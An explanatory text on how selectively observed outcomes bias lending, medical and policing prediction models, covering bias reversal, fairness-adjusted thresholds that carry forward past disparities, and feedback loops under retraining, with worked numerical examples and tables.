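So far the model has predicted repayment using only approved applicants. To avoid discarding most of the applications, analysts sometimes use labels that exist for everyone. They can train a model to predict the past decision or count every rejected applicant as a defaulter. The same 300 applicants per group then get very different scores.

| What the model predicts | Records used | Group A | Group B |
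|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Past approval | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Repayment, counting rejected applicants as defaulters | All applicants | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| True chance of repayment | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Rambachan and Roth prove that the last two of these labels always pass on the old bias. Raising a group's bar can only reduce the share of its applicants whom the lender approved, so a model of past approval becomes less favourable to the group. The number who both received a loan and repaid it can also only fall, because every creditworthy applicant whom the lender newly rejects is wrongly counted as a defaulter. In group B, 100 of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, but the third label records those 100 as failures.

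Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues help explain the change of direction by splitting the gap between two groups' average predictions into differences in base rates, in measurement error (how wrongly the label measures the outcome), and in estimation error (how wrongly the model estimates the label). Base rates are equal in this example, so the gap comes from the two kinds of error. When the model predicts repayment among approved applicants, the labels are correct, and B's advantage of 0.1 is entirely estimation error, caused by who is in the sample. When the analyst counts rejected applicants as defaulters, everyone is in the sample and the model estimates the label perfectly, but the label is wrong more often for B, so B's disadvantage of 0.2 is entirely measurement error.

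Predicting past approval is common in hiring software and may have happened in lending. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student-loan company, trained its underwriting models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Earnest settled without admitting any of the allegations, according to the agreement the office published.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested all three labels on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City police programme of street stops and searches. The public data for 2008 to 2013 cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. Each record includes the person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place, the officer's stated reason for the stop, and the result of any search. Kallus and Zhou used records from the same programme in their study of fairness adjustments.

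Rambachan and Roth kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, so that they knew the outcome in every case. They treated the officer's stated reason, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as private information. They fitted a model on half of the data to predict contraband from everything, including that reason. They then used the model on the other half to decide which searches a hypothetical officer would have made, and treated the remaining searches as if they had never happened. They made this officer more or less prejudiced by changing the cut-offs for the two groups. The officer always searched half of the people, but the share of those searched who were Black ranged from 80% to 95%.

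Finally, they trained new models on each synthetic dataset, this time without the officer's reason, and counted how many Black people each model placed in the riskier half. As prejudice increased, that number fell for the model that predicted contraband among people searched, but rose for the model that predicted the search and for the one that treated everyone unsearched as innocent.

The simulation confirms that the effects can appear in finite data with an ordinary statistical model (logistic regression). It is weaker evidence about real policing, because the hypothetical officer follows exactly the kind of cut-off rule the theorem assumes, and everyone in the data had already seemed suspicious enough for a real officer to search them.

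### Recording untested patients as healthy

The third label is routine in medical research. Researchers who build models to predict sepsis or hospital infections often define the illness by a laboratory result and record untested patients as negative. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when doctors test some groups less than others.

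"Disparate censorship" means any difference in testing rates between groups, while "undertesting" means a difference between patients who have the same risk. The distinction resembles the one between unequal approval rates and unequal approval bars. A hospital may have good reason to test a healthier group less often. But if it also requires a higher risk before testing that group, it will miss cases and record those patients as healthy.

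Chang and colleagues find that undertesting does not always make a model rank patients worse in one group than in another. No gap appears if the two groups have the same mix of features and the same risk at every value of those features. Because the model does not use group membership, the missed diagnoses then affect its estimates for both groups equally. A gap does appear when doctors undertest the group with riskier features. In the simulations, undertesting the lower-risk group changed little, because it had fewer cases to miss. Gaps can also arise when the same features signal different risks in the two groups, as symptoms of heart disease can in women and men. These results concern only how well the model ranks patients, and a model that ranks them correctly can still underestimate everyone's risk.

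Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how often emergency departments at two American teaching hospitals ordered laboratory tests. Before any adjustment, the Boston hospital ordered a complete blood count on 69.6% of visits by white patients and 60.5% of visits by Black patients. Matching visits by age, sex, main complaint and the triage nurse's rating of urgency removed most of the difference.

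| Test, Boston hospital, matched visits | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The hospital in Michigan showed similar gaps. If doctors missed infections among the patients they did not culture, a model that treats those patients as uninfected could underestimate Black patients' risk. A similar model for heart damage could underestimate white patients' risk, since they had fewer troponin tests. The study could not establish why the gaps arose. They may reflect prejudice, or clinical differences that the four matching variables did not capture, so they show disparate censorship but do not prove that either group was tested too little.

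### Few labels, thin files and rigid models

A stricter approval standard also leaves fewer repayment records to learn from. The standard error of an estimated repayment rate, which measures its typical random error, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of loans. A group with a quarter as many loans has twice the standard error if its repayment rate is the same. Unlike the errors from private information, this error has no fixed direction, so the model may overestimate the group's repayment rate in one dataset and underestimate it in the next.

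Scores can also be noisy because the lender knows little about each applicant. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, by linking the credit records of 50 million people to data on mortgages and personal characteristics. They estimated the risk of people whose mortgage applications had failed from how those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. By the ranking measure used for the heart models, the score was 7% to 9% less predictive for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

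Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave disadvantaged groups more weight, but neither narrowed the gap much. Their dataset was so large that a shortage of labels was probably not the main problem, although it could be for a small lender. About half of the gap came from the contents of the credit files, including past defaults, a narrow range of loan types and "thin" files with few loans or few years of history. Past refusals can produce thin files, because someone who never gets a loan cannot build a record of repaying one.

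Noise matters even if it is right on average. A careful lender discounts an unreliable score and relies more on what it knows about the group as a whole. In the simplest version of this calculation, where true risk and noise both follow bell curves, the weight on an individual's score is

variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise).

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If noise and true risk vary equally for everyone else, the weight on their scores is 1/2. For minority applicants it is 1/(1 + 2.2²), or about 0.17, so a strong applicant has little chance to stand out. In their full model, where lenders also use other information, making the scores equally precise would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half.

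Rigid models create another error, even when data are missing at random. Suppose one recorded feature, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and the true chance of repayment is 1 − (1 − x)², which rises quickly and then levels off. The lender approved members of group A with x above 0.4 and members of B with x above 0.7. If an analyst fits a straight line to each group's loans, B's line follows the flatter upper part of the curve and gives predictions that are too high at lower values of x. At x = 0.5, the true chance is 0.75, but the predictions are 0.76 for A and 0.87 for B.

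This apparent bias reversal depends on the shape of the curve. If the true chance is x², which rises slowly and then steeply, the correct value at x = 0.5 is 0.25, and the lines predict 0.24 for A and 0.14 for B. B, the group with the harsher bar, now gets the worse score. A flexible model would avoid imposing a straight line, but it would still have no loans from B below 0.7 to learn from.

### Models that cannot use group membership

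The separate scores above assume that the model can use group membership, which American lenders cannot do with race or sex. A group-blind model pools both groups' records. In the interview example, 220 of the 300 approved applicants from both groups repaid, so everyone gets a score of 0.73. If the officer had used a bar of 0.5 for both groups, everyone would have scored 0.70, so the harsher treatment of B raised both groups' scores equally.

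Pooling can help when one group has records in a range where the other has none. In the straight-line example, A has loans with values of x between 0.4 and 0.7, and B doesn't. Because x has the same relationship to repayment in both groups, a flexible group-blind model could use A's loans to score B correctly in that range.

When recorded features differ by group, the direction of the bias depends on which features the affected people have. Rambachan and Roth consider a single yes-or-no feature that nearly all white people have and nearly all Black people lack. If the feature reveals race perfectly, a group-blind model behaves like one that includes race, and the reversal result holds. If the match is imperfect, the Black people whom officers search only because of prejudice may share the feature typical of white people. Adding them to the data then lowers the model's estimates mostly for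 white people, and the gap between the groups moves in the opposite direction from the theorem. The errors of a group-blind model, such as those Coots and colleagues found in their loan audit, are therefore poor evidence for or against bias reversal.

### Where the reversal result stops

Rambachan and Roth's theorem still holds if officers misjudge risk, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to the outcome and the private information, and that extreme mistakes are not too common. If extreme mistakes were common, officers applying a very high bar might mostly approve people they had greatly overrated, who would not be especially safe.

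The theorem is more sensitive to the kind of discrimination. It assumes that decision-makers understand both groups equally well but demand more of one. Suppose instead that the loan officer interviews group A but not group B, and approves 100 of B's 300 applicants at random. About 60 of them repay, and the model learns 0.6 for B and 0.7 for A. If B had been given the same interviews and held to the same standard as A, it would also have scored 0.7. The harsher treatment lowers B's score, so the model inherits the bias even though it predicts repayment from correct records. Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

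Wrong labels can cancel the reversal too. In the original example, 80 of group B's 100 borrowers repaid. If the lender wrongly recorded 15 of those 80 as defaulters, B's learned score would be 0.65, below A's 0.7. Disparities can also arise without a prejudiced decision. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) shows that an algorithm can discriminate because its inputs differ systematically between people who would behave in the same way.

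Even when the bias reverses, the favourable score is wrong. Suppose a lender gains $1 on each repaid loan and loses $3 on each default, so that it breaks even at a 75% chance of repayment. Using the learned scores from the interview example, it would reject everyone in group A, who score 0.7, and approve all 300 applicants in group B, who score 0.8. Only 180 of them would repay, so the lender would lose $180 overall. The other 120 would default on loans that the lender would have refused had it used the correct score of 0.6.

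*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) analyses this problem for a firm that inherits a prejudiced decision-maker's data and trusts the score it builds from them. The more prejudiced the data, the less the firm earns from a model trained on accepted applicants, because it accepts more unqualified people. Jin compares this model with one that predicts past acceptance and so repeats the prejudice. If accepting everyone would lose money, and some further technical conditions hold, the second model earns more once past prejudice exceeds a certain level. In the example, predicting past approval gives group B a score of 0.33, so the lender rejects them all and loses nothing.

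## How fairness-adjusted thresholds carry the old disparity forward

So far the lender has used the same cut-off for everyone. A lender worried about unequal treatment can instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalize true positive rates, as the equal opportunity criterion requires. But if it measures those rates on past borrowers, they can be equal in that data and still differ widely among applicants.

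### How a lender sets the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues designed the adjustment as a separate step after training. Let F_a(θ) be the share of group a's creditworthy members who score θ or lower. A threshold of θ wrongly rejects these people, so the true positive rate is 1 − F_a(θ). To give every group a true positive rate of ρ, the analyst finds the threshold θ_a at which

F_a(θ_a) = 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 80%, each group's threshold falls just above the lowest-scoring fifth of its creditworthy members.

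The criterion does not set the value of ρ. A higher ρ means approving more creditworthy people but also more who would default, so the analyst calculates the profit at each value and picks the most profitable one. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Meeting it usually requires a lottery for applicants whose scores fall between two thresholds.

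Hardt and colleagues tested fairness-adjusted thresholds on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. One threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity earned 92.8% and equalised odds earned 80.2%. The outcome was whether a person fell 90 days behind on any account known to the credit bureau TransUnion, so someone refused by one lender could still have a record with another. A single lender's own loan book doesn't include other lenders' records.

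The procedure needs only summary statistics, not the original files. This makes it easy to apply, but it does not prompt the analyst to ask who is missing from the statistics. Hardt and colleagues do warn that reliable outcomes are not always available and that meeting their criterion does not prove a rule fair.

### What the adjustment does to two identical groups

In the running example, groups A and B are identical, and each has 500 creditworthy applicants. Under the old thresholds of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, the lender's records contain 420 of A's creditworthy applicants and 255 of B's.

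Because the scores are accurate and evenly spread, the number of creditworthy people at each score is proportional to the score. A threshold t then approves a share 1 − t² of a group's creditworthy members. Among those on record, who all scored at least the old bar b, it approves (1 − t²)/(1 − b²). Setting that measured rate to 80% gives

t = √(1 − 0.8(1 − b²)),

which is 0.573 for A and 0.769 for B. On the records, the new rule approves 336 of 420 creditworthy borrowers in A and 204 of 255 in B, exactly 80% in each. But both groups have 500 creditworthy applicants, so the real rates are 67% and 41%.

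The lender could have made the same number of loans, about 658, with one threshold for everyone:

| | Separate thresholds | One threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for A and B | 0.573 and 0.769 | 0.671 for both |
| True positive rate on the records, A and B | 80% and 80% | 65% and 100% |
| True positive rate among all applicants, A and B | 67% and 41% | 55% and 55% |
| Loans repaid | 540 | 550 |

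The groups are identical, so the single threshold treats them equally. In the records, though, it appears unfair to A, because A's records include many borrowers with modest scores and B's include nobody below 0.7. An analyst who corrects this apparent unfairness lowers the threshold for A and raises it for B, the group that already faced the higher bar. This adjustment creates the entire gap, and it costs the lender money because the lender turns away members of B with a 75% chance of repaying and lends to members of A with a 60% chance.

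### Why the old ratio survives

The gap does not depend on evenly spread scores. Let π_a be the share of group a's creditworthy members whom the old policy approved, and let ρ be the share of those people whom the new rule approves. Let σ_a be the share it approves among the group's other creditworthy members, whom the old policy rejected. The true positive rate among all applicants is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, T = 1) = ρπ_a + σ_a(1 − π_a).

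The lender can measure ρ and equalise it between groups, but its repayment records contain nothing about σ_a. If the new rule approves only people whom the old policy would have approved, σ_a is zero and the real rate is ρπ_a. The old policy approved 84% of creditworthy people in A and 51% in B. Multiplying each by ρ = 0.8 gives the 67% and 41% above.

Since ρ is the same for both groups, it cancels when one rate is divided by the other. Under the adjusted rule, creditworthy members of A are therefore still 1.65 times as likely as those of B to get a loan, the same ratio as under the old policy. A stricter lender that aimed for a measured rate of 50% would actually approve 42% of creditworthy members of A and 25.5% of those of B. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but only because the lender approves fewer people from both groups.

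This result comes from counting people, so it holds even if the scores are inaccurate and outcomes are not missing at random. It applies whenever a model filters people who have already been selected by an earlier decision. Kallus and Zhou mention an earlier proposal for a model to check the people whom police officers had already picked out for a stop. The share of innocent people stopped under such a system is the share the officers pick out, multiplied by the share of those whom the model approves for a stop. If the model's error rate for innocent people who had been picked out were the same in every group, the shares of innocent people stopped would still differ between groups by the same ratio as in the officers' choices.

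The problem is worse when a lender judges a policy only by the loans it approved. Every creditworthy person in those records got a loan, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in every group, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the measured gap is therefore always zero, whatever the real gap is. The paper also simulates a lending market in which an applicant's credit score, from 1 to 10, rises by one after a repaid loan and falls by one after a default. Three learning algorithms designed to equalise true positive rates, but which measured them only on accepted applicants, ended with real gaps of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41. An algorithm designed only to maximise profit ended with 0.38. When the researchers gave one of the three fairness algorithms everyone's true outcomes, its gap fell from 0.37 to 0.05.

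### Kallus and Zhou's conditions

A new model will often approve some people whom the old policy rejected, so σ_a is not always zero. Kallus and Zhou ask when an adjusted rule still disadvantages one group. They define fairness relative to a population, since a rule can satisfy equal opportunity among past borrowers and violate it among all applicants. For any population E, the "inequity of opportunity" between groups a and b is

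ε(E) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, E) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b, E).

A positive ε means the rule disadvantages group b. The adjustment makes ε zero among past borrowers (Z = 1), and any ε that remains in the target population (T = 1) is residual unfairness.

Proposition 1 measures it. For each group, let

Δ_a(θ) = F_a(θ | Z = 1) − F_a(θ | T = 1),

which is the real true positive rate at threshold θ minus the measured one. The real rate equals the measured rate plus Δ, and the adjustment has made the measured rates equal, so they cancel:

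ε(T = 1) = Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b).

In the running example, Δ is −0.128 for A and −0.392 for B. The records overstate the rule's performance in both groups, by 26 percentage points more in B than in A.

The other propositions use first-order stochastic dominance. One set of scores dominates another if, at every threshold, its share of scores above the threshold is at least as large as the other's. Equivalently, you could turn the lower set into the higher one by raising some scores and lowering none. In the running example, the scores of creditworthy borrowers on record dominate those of all creditworthy applicants in the same group, because the old policy screened out the lowest scorers.

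Proposition 2 covers what Kallus and Zhou call strong disparate benefit of the doubt. Compared with all creditworthy members of their group, the creditworthy people in the records have scores that are no higher in group a and no lower in group b, and the scores differ in at least one group. No rule adjusted on the records can then favour b over a, and at least one such rule disadvantages b. Proposition 3 adds that if the score distributions of recorded and all creditworthy people differ at every threshold between 0 and 1 in both groups, every adjusted rule disadvantages b, except the trivial ones that approve everyone or nobody.

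A lender meets the condition in Proposition 2 if it approves half of the men by lottery but only women with high scores. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each sex has 450 creditworthy applicants with a score of 0.9 and 250 with a score of 0.5. If a new rule approves every man who scores 0.9 and no man who scores 0.5, its true positive rate for men is 64%, both in the lender's records and in reality. All the creditworthy women on record score 0.9, so to match 64% in its records, the lender must turn away about a third of high-scoring women at random. It then approves only 41% of all creditworthy women.

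Few lenders would behave this way, because a lottery wastes money. A lender that wants repayment prefers high scores in every group, so the records of both groups skew towards high scores and the strong condition fails. Proposition 4 gives a weaker condition that such a lender can meet. It requires a range of thresholds within which every value of Δ_a exceeds every value of Δ_b. If both groups' adjusted thresholds fall in that range, the rule disadvantages b. For groups A and B, the range runs from 0.40 to 0.91, which covers every measured true positive rate above about 33%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the calculation with π_a gives the same disadvantage at lower rates.

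Proposition 5 relaxes the condition when group a's recorded creditworthy members also score higher than group b's. Group a's adjusted threshold is then at least as high as group b's, so Δ_a needs to exceed Δ_b only for pairs of thresholds where a's is at least as high.

These five propositions hold for any score. The missing-at-random assumption matters for interpreting them, because without it a score learned from past borrowers may not be an applicant's real chance of repaying. The same results apply to people who would default, where Kallus and Zhou use the term "disparate suspicion". A rule adjusted for equalised odds can fail in the target population because of either disparate benefit of the doubt or disparate suspicion.

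### Gaps that arise without a harsher bar

Residual unfairness can also arise when the old policy used the same threshold for both groups, as it did for A and C at 0.4. C's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so 400 of its 1,000 applicants are creditworthy. The old policy approved 75% of C's creditworthy applicants and 84% of A's. After the thresholds are adjusted to give both groups a measured rate of 80%, the real rates are 60% for C and 67% for A.

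The adjustment helps C here by setting its threshold at 0.506. At A's threshold of 0.573, only 49% of C's creditworthy members would have got loans. But real equality requires a threshold of 0.458. Adjusting on past borrowers can correct too little when groups differ in creditworthiness but faced the same approval threshold in the past. If the groups are equally creditworthy but faced different thresholds, the adjustment introduces a disparity that a single threshold would have avoided.

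Kallus and Zhou found the same kind of shortfall in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants. The applicants formed two groups of equal size, one of which was worse off in both number of bank accounts and past missed payments. The simulated lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying. Every adjusted rule with a measured true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 disadvantaged the worse-off group in reality. Whatever the threshold for the better-off group, the adjustment set a higher threshold for the worse-off group than it would have if everyone's outcomes had been known. Because the old policy was random, the new rules also approved some people it had rejected, so the disadvantage did not depend on σ_a being zero.

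Which group loses depends on how the old policy screened people. Kallus and Zhou showed this with older data on credit-card applications and payment defaults, comparing cardholders below and above the median age of about 32. They treated all accepted applicants as the target population, then hid some of them as though the issuer had rejected them.

| Cardholders hidden | Correlation of the screening variable with being young | Group that adjusted rules disadvantage |
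|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth by income | −0.32 | Younger |
| Lowest tenth by income per dependent | 0.03 | Older |

Neither screening rule uses age. Income per dependent is almost unrelated to age, because older people in the data have both larger households and larger incomes, yet screening on it still left a gap. A lender therefore can't rule out the problem by checking that its old criteria were uncorrelated with group membership. These results cover only a range of thresholds, and the researchers chose the screening rules themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how real card issuers behave.

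### When past borrowers give the right answer

If the old policy approved people by lottery, with odds that depended only on their group, then within each group the creditworthy people it rejected have the same distribution of scores as those it approved. A new rule approves the same share of both, so σ_a equals ρ and the real true positive rate equals the measured one. Kallus and Zhou show in Proposition 7 that, when data are missing at random, selection on group membership alone leaves the gap in true positive rates the same in the records as in the target population. Such selection is the crudest form of discrimination, and it is the one that a fairness adjustment can fully correct. Kallus and Zhou expect it to be rare, since most unequal screening works through proxies such as neighbourhood or income.

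Selection can even depend on the outcome. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study training data that are missing a random share of one group's successful cases, perhaps because those people had other options. Suppose two thirds of the applicants in some range of features would repay, but only a third of those repayers stay in the data. The data then contain two repayers for every three defaulters, and a model trained for accuracy would reject everyone in the range. Requiring equal opportunity on the same data prevents this, because the true positive rate is calculated only from people who repay, and losing some of them at random does not change how the rest score.

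Blum and Stangl prove that when creditworthy people in one group are missing from the data at random, the most accurate rule satisfying equal opportunity on that data is also the best rule for the real population. They also assume equal base rates, equally predictable outcomes in both groups, labels that are not too noisy and a large enough unaffected group. But creditworthy people are seldom missing from lenders' data at random. A lender with an approval cutoff has no repayment data on those who scored below it, which distorts the true positive rate.

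Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, assume that a model's average error within each group is the same in the training data and the target population, so that only the sizes of the groups differ. Under this assumption, error rates that are equal across groups in the training data are also equal in the target population. Enforcing equal error rates can still make the model less accurate overall, unless the minority makes up a large enough share of the target population. If errors within a group also change, as they do for A and B, Maity and colleagues regard enforcing parity on the training data as pointless, because it may not hold on other data.

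A lender could instead require equal approval rates, a criterion known as demographic or statistical parity. This criterion does not involve repayment, so the lender can compare all applicants, whether or not it lent to them. For the identical groups A and B, it would lead to a single threshold. It is crude for groups that really differ in creditworthiness. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. In their credit-score study, demographic parity kept only 69.8% of the maximum profit.

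The accuracy of such a rule would still be uncertain because some outcomes are missing. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that when fairness means statistical parity and accuracy means the share of correct decisions, an analyst can sometimes prove that an existing rule is inefficient whatever the missing outcomes were. In those cases, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

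### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou's main evidence from real decisions comes from New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict which people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon were innocent, based on the police precinct, the person's sex, the type of location and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. They then imagined the police using the model to decide whom to stop, and adjusted it so that, among the people who had been stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group.

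A model that chooses whom to stop applies to everyone in the city, so data on past stops represent the wrong population. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to estimate the rates for the whole city, a technique that can also serve as a remedy. They made a second version of the rule that satisfied equalised odds.

| Group | Equal opportunity: innocent people wrongly targeted | Equalised odds: innocent people wrongly targeted | Equalised odds: weapon carriers missed |
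|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, measured on the stops | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% | 12% |

The equal opportunity rule would wrongly target innocent white Hispanic people almost twice as often as innocent white people. The equalised odds rule would make the gaps among innocent people slightly smaller, which Kallus and Zhou attribute to its extra randomness. But it would also miss 22% of white people carrying weapons and only 12% of white Hispanic people carrying them, so white people would get more benefit of the doubt whether or not they were innocent.

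### Do precinct residents represent the people police meet?

These citywide figures depend on how Kallus and Zhou weighted the stops. They gave each stop a weight equal to the share of city residents with that race and precinct, divided by the share of stops with the same race and precinct, using population figures from the 2010 American Community Survey and capping the weights at 10. Within one racial group, the weights therefore differ only between precincts. The estimate for a group rises above 11% if a larger share of its residents than of its stops are in precincts where the model makes more mistakes about that group.

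The weighting assumes that, within a race and precinct, residents in general resemble the people officers stopped in every other recorded respect. This is hard to accept for the officers' reasons for suspicion, since most residents have never given an officer cause to record one. Kallus and Zhou also note that the judge in the case over the programme thought some of these reasons, such as "furtive movement", might be proxies for discrimination. That fits poorly with Kallus and Zhou's assumption that such features play no part in the bias.

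The other assumption is that the people who live in a precinct are representative of the people police meet there. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) gives an extreme counterexample from its analysis of New York's precincts, the Central Park precinct, which has 25 recorded residents, so officers there mostly meet visitors. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) stresses the importance of mobility data, which could help show where people spend their time.

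Researchers have long disagreed about the right comparison for police stops. The court-appointed NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) compares the 4.4 million stops at issue in the court case with the city's residents in 2010. Black people made up 52% of the stops and about 23% of residents, while white people made up 10% of the stops and 33% of residents. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss explain in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy* that others have argued that stop rates reflect each group's crime rate or conditions in particular neighbourhoods. The IACP, a police chiefs' association, similarly argues in *Rethinking Racial Disparities in Police Stops* that comparisons with a citywide population overstate bias.

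Ridgeway's *Analysis of Racial Disparities* (2007) found problems with all the usual benchmarks, including residents, people arrested and crime suspects. The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion about racial bias. RAND's *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?* reports that officers stopped Black people 20% to 30% less often than their share of crime-suspect descriptions would predict. That comparison is fair only if suspects of every race are equally exposed to the police.

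Data on suspects would suit Kallus and Zhou's table less well than data on residents, because the table concerns mistakes about innocent people, whom suspect descriptions do not describe. The court in the stop-and-frisk case reasoned similarly. According to Prison Legal News, it rejected the city's argument from suspect data because nearly 90% of stops led to no summons or arrest. It also found that using local suspect data to choose whom to stop amounted to "indirect racial profiling", as quoted in the NYPD Monitor's *Twentieth Report* (2024).

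The best target population would be the people present in the streets that officers patrol. Counting residents gives full weight to quiet precincts where the police might seldom use the model, and no weight to commuters and visitors. The study is good evidence that error rates equalised on past stops may not stay equal in another plausible population, but its figures of 14% to 20% are much less certain.

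### How this fits with bias reversal

Kallus and Zhou conclude that harsh past treatment of a group carries forward when a model is adjusted for fairness. Rambachan and Roth prove that such treatment can make a model more favourable to the group, but their theorem covers only models trained without correcting for selection or imposing a fairness criterion. Both results are correct because they concern different uses of a score, and Rambachan and Roth cite Kallus and Zhou for the fairness-adjusted case.

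Both effects can occur in the same data. In the earlier example, the loan officer whose interviews go unrecorded uses bars of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Each group now has 300 applicants with the weak file, split equally among those with a 40%, 60% and 80% chance of being creditworthy, and 300 with the strong file, split equally among 60%, 80% and 100%. Each group therefore has 420 creditworthy members, 180 with weak files and 240 with strong ones.

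| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score, weak and strong files | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Creditworthy borrowers on record, weak and strong files | 140 and 240 | 80 and 180 |
| Real true positive rate, one threshold of 0.75 | 57% | 100% |
| Real true positive rate, after adjustment on the records | 57% | 52% |

With a single threshold of 0.75, the lender approves only strong files from A but everyone from B, because the officer's harsher screening inflated B's scores. This advantage for B is called bias reversal. If the lender then adjusts for equal opportunity and keeps its rule for A, it approves 240 of A's 380 creditworthy borrowers on record, or 63%. To match this rate on B's records, it must reject all of B's weak files and, by lottery, about 9% of its strong ones. B then has a small disadvantage instead of a large advantage, since A's strong files are all still approved.

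The adjustment removes B's advantage because a group's threshold depends only on how its members rank against one another. If every score in B is 0.1 too high, B's threshold also rises by 0.1 and no decision changes. But the groups still differ in who got into the records. Among creditworthy people, the officer approved 100% of those with strong files and 78% of those with weak files in A, compared with 75% and 44% in B. B's records therefore contain relatively few of the people the new rule rejects, so the rule appears to serve B better than it does.

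If past decision-makers used no private information and the analyst can learn accurate scores, there is no inflation for the adjustment to remove. This is true of groups A and B in the running example, where the unadjusted scores with one threshold were already fair and the adjustment could only harm B.

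## How the new model's approvals shape the next round of data

Once a lender starts using a new model, that model's approvals become the historical policy for the next one. The lender will retrain on the loans it has just made, so any group the new model approved too rarely will again have too few records.

Like the microlending company that D'Amour advised, a lender can detect its wrong approvals but not its wrong rejections, so retraining corrects only the wrong approvals. Suppose a lender breaks even when 60% of borrowers repay, and its model misjudges two types of applicant. One type scores 0.65 but has a 55% chance of repaying. The other scores 0.55 but has a 70% chance. The lender approves the first type, sees 45 of every 100 borrowers default, and lowers the score when it retrains. It rejects the second type, so it gets no repayment records that would lead it to change the score. Pacchiano,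 Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe this as getting stuck with a "self-fulfilling model". *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) points out that the training data accumulate bias as these false rejections continue.

This asymmetry can turn random error into a lasting disadvantage for a group with few records. Suppose borrowers with a certain type of file repay 80% of the time, and the lender breaks even at 75%. If the lender has 100 past loans to these borrowers, there is about a 9% chance that fewer than 75% of them were repaid. With 25 loans, the chance is 22%. A lender that stops approving these borrowers after an unlucky sample will never see the loans that would correct its estimate, whereas one that keeps lending after a lucky sample will see its estimate move towards the true rate.

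### A second round for groups A and B

In the running example, the fairness adjustment set thresholds of 0.573 for group A and 0.769 for group B. Suppose the lender uses these thresholds as the approval bars for 1,000 new applicants from each group, with the same spread of scores as before. It then retrains only on these latest approvals and again sets thresholds that approve 80% of the creditworthy borrowers on record in each group.

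| Groups A and B | Original policy | First adjusted rule | Second adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.400 and 0.700 | 0.573 and 0.769 | 0.680 and 0.821 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 84% and 51% | 67% and 41% | 54% and 33% |
| Ratio of these rates | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Observed repayment rate | 70% and 85% | 79% and 88% | 84% and 91% |

Each round multiplies both groups' true positive rates by 0.8, so the rates fall but their ratio stays the same. The lender doesn't see this decline because it measures a true positive rate of 80% for both groups in every round. Its repayment rates also keep rising, so the model seems to be improving.

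The decline comes from applying the 80% target repeatedly. A lender that aimed to approve every creditworthy borrower on record would keep the original bars of 0.4 and 0.7 indefinitely, and the ratio would stay at 1.65.

Keeping the earlier data slows the decline. If the lender pools the original loans with those from the first adjusted rule, the second rule's true positive rates are 60% and 37% instead of 54% and 33%. The rates still fall because the pool contains two rounds of high scorers but only one round of people between the old and new thresholds. An analyst who corrects for this imbalance gets the first adjusted thresholds again, and the rates stay at 67% and 41%. Neither method changes the ratio between the two rates, because no round contains anyone from group B with a score below 0.7.

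Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, also found little benefit from reusing old data. They simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants per round and credit scores that changed in response to the lender's model. A method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost identically to one that used only the latest acceptances.

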